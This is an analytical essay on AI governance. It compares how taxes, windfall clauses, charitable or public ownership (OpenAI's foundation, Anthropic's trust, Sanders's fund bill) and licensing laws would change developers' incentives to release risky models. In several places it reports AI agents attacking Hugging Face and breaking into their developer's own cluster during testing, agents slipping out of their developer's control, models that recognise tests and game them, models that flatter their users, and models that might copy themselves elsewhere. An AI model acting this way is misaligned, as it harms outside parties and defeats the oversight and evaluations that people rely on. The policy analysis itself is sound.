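In millions of dollars, releasing now is worth 100 − 2% × 500 = 90 to the company and delaying is worth 90 − 1% × 500 = 85, so the company releases now.

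Under a 50% profit tax with full loss relief, the government takes half of any profit and refunds half of any loss. Releasing now is then worth 45 and delaying 42.5, so the company still releases now. Any other rate below 100% gives the same result, because the tax shrinks both values in the same proportion.

A Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the expected harm to outsiders, would change the company's choice. The company would owe 2% × 9,500 = 190 if it released now and 95 if it delayed. Releasing would then be worth −100 and delaying −10. Delaying would be better than releasing, but both would lose money, so the company would do best to abandon the model or find a safer way to build it. The example leaves out the benefits to customers, and if those are large, abandoning the model could be a mistake.

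| Tax or charge | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 85 |
| 50% profit tax, full loss relief | 45 | 42.5 |
| 50% profit tax, no loss relief | 41 | 40.45 |
| 60% profit tax, no loss relief | 31.2 | 31.54 |
| 3% revenue tax | 87 | 82.3 |
| Charge equal to expected outside harm | −100 | −10 |

Governments rarely refund losses in cash. They usually let a company subtract a loss from later profits, which doesn't help a company that a disaster has destroyed. Without any relief for losses, a 50% tax takes half of the profit if all goes well, but the company bears the whole loss if there is a disaster. This nearly closes the gap between the two options, and at rates above about 56% the company prefers to delay, so a steep profit tax can make a company more careful even if it wasn't designed to.

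This works only if the company expects to lose $500 million. If bankruptcy limited its shareholders' loss to $100 million, the company would release now at any tax rate below 100%.

A revenue tax gives no relief for losses either, but the rates in Casar's bill are far too low to change the company's choice. If the 100 and 90 are revenue, a 3% tax narrows the gap between the options from 5 to 4.7. The company would prefer to delay only if the rate exceeded 50%.

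### A smaller prize for winning

The company in this example has no rivals. In the two-developer model described earlier, the gain from deploying a risky system was *V* − *L*, the difference between the payoffs for being first and second. Taxing both developers at the same rate shrinks that difference but leaves it positive, so both still deploy. The incentive disappears only if the loser does as well as the winner, and in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sharing the gains equally removes the pressure to deploy early.

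*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge of this kind to Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, in which enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another. In the model, the pledge's effect on safety depends on how much the teams value the winner's donations. If two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, but value money given to good causes as highly as their own profit, requiring the winner to give away half of the prize lowers enmity from 1 to 0.5. When both teams know each other's capability, this cuts the probability of disaster from 67% to 42%. If the teams place no value on the donations, the pledge has no effect on safety. A profit tax would likewise have no effect if the developers did not care what the government did with the money.

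*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the prize for winning separately from the rest of a company's value. In its illustrative numbers, three developers compete for a prize worth three times as much as each one's remaining business. They get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Taxing both at the same rate would not slow them, because the prize would still be worth three times as much as the business. By the model's formula, a tax that took two thirds of the prize and nothing else would lengthen the period to about 29 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

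Those percentages suggest that a windfall tax, which falls on unusually large gains, would restrain a race better than an ordinary profit tax, though they are not forecasts. Such a tax would have to cover every serious contestant, and the contestants would have to believe that a government could still collect it after one of them had won. They also want things the tax would not reach. A place in history cannot be taxed, and a government would be unlikely to tax its own military lead.

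### Developers with no profit to tax

A profit tax has no immediate effect on a company that makes no profit. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) pay no federal corporate income tax for this reason. According to Fortune, Anthropic's securities filing for the third quarter of 2026 showed revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. A 50% profit tax would have collected nothing, while a 3% tax on all of that revenue would have collected $510 million and nearly doubled the operating loss. Casar says an advantage of his tax is that it would bring in money even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies became profitable.

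Higher costs might slow development by reducing investment. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that slowing AI conflicts with raising money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. They expect a tax on computing power to discourage training, but think a tax on a true windfall would not reduce investment.

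Token taxes fall mainly on the use of finished models. *Position* (2026), an academic paper that argues for them, counts this as an advantage because it avoids distorting AI development. Someone worried about misalignment will see it as a drawback, since much of the danger comes from training and from a developer's internal use of its own models. Casar's original essay proposed measuring both tokens and the computing power used in training, but his bill replaces computing power with revenue.

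Less investment might not reduce risk. A company short of money might cut safety research before the work that wins customers. Investment could also move to other countries, an objection Republican Senator Mike Rounds raises in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). This is a fair criticism of Wyden's plan, which applies to data centres in the United States and leaves foreign ones for later. A tax on sales to American customers would be harder to avoid. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the revenue from a tax on AI value at the point of use does not depend on where the servers are. But such a tax would not affect a Chinese developer that served only Chinese customers.

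If charities and ministries ran every AI developer, a profit tax would collect nothing, however dangerous their systems were. PRIA says Casar's bill excludes some research and non-profit uses, so it might also collect little. Warren's energy tax could still make training more expensive, but a ministry could ask for a larger budget.

### Measuring what the charge is for

The risk charge in the example worked because the regulator knew the chances of disaster, but its estimates did not have to be exact. To make the company delay, the charge for releasing now has to exceed the charge for delaying by more than $5 million. Since outsiders stand to lose $9,500 million, an estimated difference in risk of just over 0.05 percentage points is enough. The true difference was one percentage point, so the regulator could underestimate it almost twentyfold and the company would still delay.

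However, the regulator has to detect which version is safer. If both versions did equally well in its tests, it would charge both the same and the company would release now. This could easily happen with a model that recognised the tests and behaved well in them. A charge on risk therefore depends on the measurements that supporters of the technical diagnosis already want, including tests that models cannot game, records of how models behave in real use, and access for outside evaluators.

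For the worst risks, the charge would also be impossible to pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. A developer that exposed every American to that risk would owe more than the country's annual output. The charge would therefore amount to a ban, which a legislature could just as well enact directly.

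A government could avoid estimating probabilities by waiting for a disaster and then charging for the actual damage, much as legal liability does. But *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* asks who would collect a tax from a dangerous AI system that was already running. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that even a collectable charge can fail if developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. Suppose the company in the example had to pay for all the damage, but believed that the chance of disaster was 0.02% if it released now and 0.01% if it delayed. It would expect to pay $2 million if it released now and $1 million if it delayed, so releasing now would seem worth $98 million and delaying $89 million.

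Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges based on expected harm can also encourage too much experimentation before full release. They recommend that a regulator either approve a model at once or order a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to allow full release. They assume that the developer can reverse a trial release. That is reasonable for a model that might spread false information, but less so for one that might copy itself to other computers during the trial.

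In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel suggests a tax credit for buying AI products that have a safety certificate, and penalties for unsafe development. The certificates would also need reliable tests. A less ambitious charge could target missing precautions, which are much easier to observe than risk. For example, a government might charge a developer for every hour it ran a hacking test without live monitoring. OpenAI already had monitoring software when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so even a small charge might have persuaded it to switch the software on.

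Tax revenue could also pay for better measurement. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to correct harmful activity, redistribute AI's costs and gains, and fund its oversight. Casar's bill would put all its revenue into the fund for jobs. If Congress diverted a tenth of the $510 million that a 3% tax could have raised from Anthropic in one quarter, evaluators would have $51 million.

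Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while opponents in the Senate can often require a larger majority for other bills. A tax that funds evaluators might therefore pass when a law requiring evaluations could not, though the President could still veto the tax.

### The case for taxing AI anyway

These taxes should also be judged by their sponsors' aims. The American government gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, compared with $404 billion from corporate taxes. If AI replaced many workers, the government would lose the taxes on their wages just as more people needed its help.

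Warren and Casar also argue that the current tax system rewards automation. An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a worker with a salary of $100,000 costs at least $107,650. If software could do the same job for $105,000, the employer would save money by buying it, even though the worker is cheaper before tax. A 3% tax that the supplier passed on in full would raise the price of the software to $108,150, and the employer would then save money by keeping the worker.

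Gordon and Patel doubt that a special tax on AI is the best answer. They describe a study by three economists in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario, most of all when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to owners of capital. Ramzanali expects such a shift to reduce tax revenue, because the law taxes capital more lightly than labour. But revenue can still grow if AI makes the economy grow fast enough. The study weakens the argument that the government will run out of money without an AI tax, but not the argument about fairness, since the budget could improve while millions of people lost their incomes.

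Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, whether or not it comes from AI. That would reach more of the people who gain from AI. In the medical practice that replaces four doctors with an AI assistant, a token tax falls on the software company, while the owners of the practice keep most of what they save on salaries. A higher tax on the owners' profits would take some of those savings. Casar replies that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas revenue from his tax would grow as companies used more AI. Gordon and Patel's approach is probably better for sharing the gains widely, and Casar's for raising money quickly if layoffs come before profits.

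Nobody knows whether mass unemployment is coming. Roll Call reports that Sam Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Casar's bill handles this uncertainty fairly well, because its tax rates stay low if unemployment stays low. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis, and the bill would then raise taxes on AI companies even if they had caused none of the layoffs. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring evidence that AI was causing the layoffs before the rates went up, though such evidence would take time to collect and the companies would dispute it.

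## Changing who owns and controls AI companies

A cash tax takes some of an AI company's money but leaves the same people deciding what to build and when to release it. If those people take risks for profit, a more direct remedy is to let somebody with less to gain make those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this voluntarily, OpenAI with a charity and Anthropic with a trust. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to do it by law, making the American public half-owner of every large AI company in the country.

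### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most work) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary and limited what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, and the non-profit would keep anything beyond that.

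Like the windfall clause, a cap this high matters only once the gains are enormous. Until then, investors have the usual reasons to hurry. Day-to-day protection came from the non-profit's board, which controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to the mission.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

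OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Money was part of the reason, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if the company had. But a charity that paid nobody in shares could also lose its researchers to a richer rival, so removing the profit motive from one organisation would not have fixed this weakness. There is no public evidence that the dismissal delayed any model. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the dismissal set off the company's effort to restructure.

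### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of the plan's critics, points out that the non-profit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The duty to weigh a public purpose is weak by itself, because directors can usually satisfy it while putting returns first, and because in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce it.

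Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could resist because state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit in control. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company, according to the Daily Journal.

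The conditions are nearly identical in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can demand precautions or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one other Foundation director did not sit on it either. The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, which gives the state time to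 go to court.

The rule about safety decisions is an unusually direct attempt to stop profit from influencing a company's choices while still letting it have investors. How much the rule covers depends on what counts as a safety decision, and OpenAI has not published how it determines this. A release date, for example, affects both revenue and safety.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence has emerged since then. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in May 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back.

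So the committee has used non-profit control to delay some models, but nobody has published which ones or for how long, and companies rarely resist a delay that does them little harm. The committee had also held its powers since September 2024, so it may have acted before the attorneys general made those powers a condition of the restructuring.

The committee did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity with the hacking test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but the agents attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. It also oversees development, but its members are part-time directors who rely on reports from the company's staff, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that they have staff of their own.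 Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the Foundation, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". By September 2026 Kolter was still the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions was in force throughout. Either employees below the directors were still rushing for commercial reasons, or the lapse had little to do with profit, as in the government-run AI test that went wrong the same month. In either case, a rule about directors' motives can't help much if the directors don't know what is happening.

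The Foundation also has its own financial interest in OpenAI. Not For Private Gain values the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's share price leaves the Foundation with less to spend on its other charitable work, such as curing diseases.

### Who can enforce a charitable mission

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, sued the company, claiming that its leaders had turned a charity into a business. Fortune (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a non-profit's duties.

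State officials are better placed. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection in June 2026, days after it filed confidentially to list its shares on the stock market. Eight states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the accusations echo earlier ones against Meta, so these suits are mostly about how OpenAI treats its customers.

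Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give Bonta's office details of all the incidents. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

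The complaint's heading cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies of any form. The 2025 agreement required OpenAI to make senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and to give the office timely information about the company's operations and its progress towards the mission. If the complaint is accurate, Bonta still needed subpoenas a year later to find out what had happened.

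### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors, starting with one of five and rising to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

This avoids the Foundation's conflict of interest, because the trust does not get richer when Anthropic does. But Anthropic has not said that the trust can halt a release. The trustees can act only through the directors they choose, and those directors have the usual duty to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' returns. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

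The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, in 2025. There is no public record of the trust preventing or delaying anything. It was in place when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025 and dropped its commitment to stop training in February 2026. Anthropic's policy called for consulting the trust about such changes, so presumably the trustees either agreed or failed to persuade the board.

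They may well have agreed, since even trustees who cared only about safety could accept Anthropic's argument that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. A trust can protect directors from greedy shareholders, but it doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with competitors.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-off tax, payable in shares, that would leave the government holding 50% of each large AI company. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, would hold the shares.

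*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a conservative research group, explains the arithmetic. A company with 100 shares could not simply hand over 50 of them, because the bill requires new shares. It would have to issue 100 more to the government, which would then hold 100 out of 200. An investor with 10 shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. If the company later issued 20 shares to its staff, it would have to issue another 20 to the government.

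The bill would give the government half of every class of share, which would weaken the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors through a special class of share. The government would get as many of those shares as the Foundation has, so the Foundation could no longer appoint directors alone. Anthropic's trust would have the same problem. The bill would also let the government's directors pursue financial solvency as one of several goals, whereas OpenAI's directors must currently ignore shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.

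The tax would apply to companies, including suppliers such as Nvidia, with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A robot maker would lose half its shares if its sales were $210 million but none if they were $190 million. The threshold also has little to do with danger. Safe Superintelligence, a company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. A company like that could train a very dangerous model without owing any tax.

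Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. Google would have to split Gemini from its search and advertising businesses, but Gemini could keep the AI data centres because they also count as AI. Antimonopoly campaigners, by contrast, want cloud computing separated from models. The clause would also take away the other businesses that Google has reason to protect. An AI company could not belong to a firm in any other line of business, so Microsoft would apparently have to give up its stake in OpenAI. Ninety days is very little time for this, since AT&T had about two years to give up its local telephone companies in the 1980s.

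A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund and cast all its votes. The President would appoint the members, with the Senate's approval, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security. Others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing a large fund. No more than four could belong to one party. The President could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though American courts have recently been weakening such protections.

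In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill doesn't set a number of seats but requires the commission to win as many as its shares allow. With half the votes, the fund could block anything that needed a majority. It could also often win contested votes, because some other shareholders would not vote or would disagree with one another.

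Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund at $7 trillion, which would allow about $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to raise this money. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects it to come from the companies' dividends, though he acknowledges that many of them make no profit. Since the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. The largest cloud companies are spending roughly $700 billion on data centres this year, so dividends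 on that scale could slow AI by using up the cash.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Munis (2026) in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*. It has not advanced beyond the Senate Finance Committee. If it passed, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, the Congressional Research Service notes in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Altman told Sanders that he supports public ownership of shares in AI companies, but not of half of the shares.

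### Whether a public owner would slow AI down

Sanders says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", and voting shares would give them that ability. A shareholder who thinks a training run is too dangerous can vote to stop it without proving that it breaks any rule. That power is useful if the cause of AI risk is technical, because nobody yet knows how to write a reliable safety test into law. But the public owner would need a reason to vote to stop a run.

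Several critics on the left think public ownership would have the opposite effect. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that it would tempt the government to relax regulations and encourage careless use of AI, because both would raise the value of its shares. (Nathan Sanders, the co-author, is not the senator.) They say Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan, in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, warns that the fund would teach hundreds of millions of citizens to think like investors. He suggests this is why the companies are fairly enthusiastic about some version of the plan.

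Alaska's experience, which Sanders cites as a model, partly supports the critics. The state pays each resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. One governor cut the payment in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the office in 2018 after promising to restore it and pay residents what they had missed.

The Deepwater Horizon disaster is a closer parallel. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service both collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling and regulated the drillers' safety. That April, a well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A presidential commission found that the agency had long pursued revenue at the expense of safety oversight, and the government split the agency up. Sanders's commission would likewise have to promote both public safety and financial solvency. In *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,'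 payable in equity*, Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who similarly objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them.

The example company from the earlier tax comparison gives an idea of how strong this temptation would be. Allowing for its own possible losses, it valued releasing a model now at $90 million and delaying at $85 million. Delaying would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, but the company would be $5 million worse off.

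A fund with half the shares would value these options at $45 million and $42.5 million. If it cared only about its shares, it would vote to release now, just as the private owners would. In that case, its owning half the company would have no effect on safety, just as a 50% profit tax with full loss relief would have none.

But delay would cost the fund only $2.5 million and spare outsiders an expected $95 million of harm, so the commission would prefer to delay if it gave that harm even 3% of its full weight. The dividend is therefore a weak temptation when the danger is clear and falls mostly on the public. It becomes a strong one when the commissioners doubt that delay would reduce the danger. Governments can easily talk themselves into that doubt when delay is certain to shrink the payment to voters and the disaster probably won't happen.

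The race between companies gives the fund another reason for caution. In the two-developer model, a company gains *V* − *L* by coming first instead of second. A fund that owned half of each developer would gain nothing if the order changed, because its gain on one company would equal its loss on the other. It would have a financial interest in a slower and safer race, at least among the companies it owned.

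But the bill would make it hard to act on this interest. The commission may not use its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, or in any way that has that effect. A vote to delay a model at OpenAI alone would leave Anthropic and Google free to overtake it, while the same vote at all three would look like the coordination that the bill prohibits. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the clause, since the government's directors would all pursue the same goals. Sanders could exempt delays that reduce a specified danger, as S. 5105 does for private companies, but he would then face the same suspicion of a cartel.

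The fund would also own no stake in Chinese developers, so it would still lose money if they overtook the American ones. And the President who chose its commissioners might care more about a military lead than about dividends.

Canada protects its public pension fund from this kind of pressure. According to the Hoover Institution, an independent process selects the fund's directors for their professional expertise, and changing its governing law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Giving an AI fund similar independence would make it harder for politicians to demand larger dividends. It would also weaken voters' ability to demand a slowdown, which is Sanders's main reason for wanting the fund.

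### Evidence from reactors and nursing homes

Studies of other dangerous industries show what happens to safety when new owners have a stronger reason to cut costs. From the late 1990s, as American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Most of the sellers were also private companies, but regulators set their prices to cover their costs. The buyers sold electricity at market prices and kept any money they saved.

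In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes over the same period at reactors they kept. This method removes the effect of anything that changed equally at all reactors, such as new technology. Safety, as measured by indicators such as fires and workers' radiation exposure, did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

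Atul Gupta and three other economists found nearly the opposite in American nursing homes. They studied homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow much of the purchase price and aim to resell within a few years. Healthier patients might choose different homes from sicker ones, so comparing death rates directly would be misleading. Since patients tend to choose a home nearby, the economists instead compared similar patients who lived at different distances from a home owned by private equity.

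A 2021 working paper estimated that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay patients by about 10%, or roughly 20,000 deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing fell, while the cost to taxpayers of each patient's stay rose by 11%. The version published in 2024 put the increase in deaths at 11% and emphasised that the harm fell on a subgroup of patients.

The difference probably lies in what an accident costs the owner. When electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue for each day of an unexpected shutdown. Many of the precautions that prevent fires and breakdowns also prevent shutdowns, so they can pay for themselves. A nursing home owner who employs fewer nurses saves money immediately, and patients' families may never learn that better care would have prevented a death. The economists Oliver Hart,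 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that private owners have strong reasons to cut costs, and that this does the most damage where a contract cannot specify the quality that suffers.

Both studies compare owners under stronger pressure to make money with owners under less. Neither compares private owners with charities or governments, so the studies show little about what public ownership would achieve.

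The worst nuclear accident happened in the Soviet Union, where the state owned industry. On 25 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, were about to test a reactor's safety equipment when the electricity grid's controller told them to keep supplying power. This delayed the test by about nine hours, leaving it to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators ran the reactor in an unstable state with safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reaction, and the reactor exploded. Soviet specialists had noticed the flaw at another plant in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it was. The explosion and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, and the radiation caused many more illnesses later.

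Nobody at Chernobyl was trying to make a profit, but demand for electricity still delayed the test, and secrecy kept the operators from learning about the flaw. Japan had a comparable disaster under private ownership. The Tokyo Electric Power Company failed to protect its Fukushima plant against a large tsunami, and three reactors melted down in 2011. A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. At both plants, the people responsible for checking safety were not independent enough of those who wanted the electricity.

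AI has examples of both patterns that economists found in reactors and nursing homes. When OpenAI's agents broke into its own research cluster, the company was harmed directly and paused valuable training, much as a reactor's owner loses money during a shutdown. A model that flatters its users is more like an understaffed nursing home, because the customer may never notice the harm and the company may earn more by not fixing it. Stronger profit incentives would probably help with the first kind of fault and make the second worse.

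Neither study can show how ownership affects the chance of a catastrophe. No reactor in Hausman's data melted down, and an owner could reduce fires and shutdowns while neglecting the risk of an accident that had not yet happened. Government inspectors were also permanently on site, working for a regulator that could shut the reactors down. That oversight continued after the utilities sold the reactors, so her results do not show what the new owners would have done without it.

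## Licensing and mandatory evaluations

Licensing would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before it trained or released a model. The regulator would have power similar to that of the American nuclear agency, which licenses every reactor and can order one to shut down. Mandatory evaluation is milder. A developer must test its model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or let someone else do so, and report the results, but it may be free to proceed whatever the results are. Supporters of the technical diagnosis favour both remedies, arguing that if developers can't be sure what their models will do, someone who did not build them should check.

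### From disclosure to permission

American laws so far mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish their precautions but not to pass a test. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a report on each new model and a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens lives.

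Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally stop training, and the law did not prevent the change.

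New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned these developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

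The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate its own model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

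A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would have the American government test AI models through a programme in the Department of Energy, which already oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would report the risks it found, but the developer could release the model whatever the results.

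The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. The programme would therefore gather evidence for a licensing system, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes harms that people who blame profit emphasise, such as a significant erosion of economic competition and healthy labour markets. A test of the model could hardly measure these harms, because they depend on how companies use the model.

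Anthropic supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Aircraft must meet safety standards before they can carry passengers, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of an AI model that failed comparable tests.

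Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers models above 10²⁵ operations from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. It names four risks: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Each developer would have at least one independent evaluator review its tests and publish the review. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

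In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wants developers to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators embedded in a company would check its precautions. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one, and limits on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes the combination as close to a licence to train.

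The second essay may cover internal use because of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened between the two essays. A rule about releases would not have applied to OpenAI's research model.

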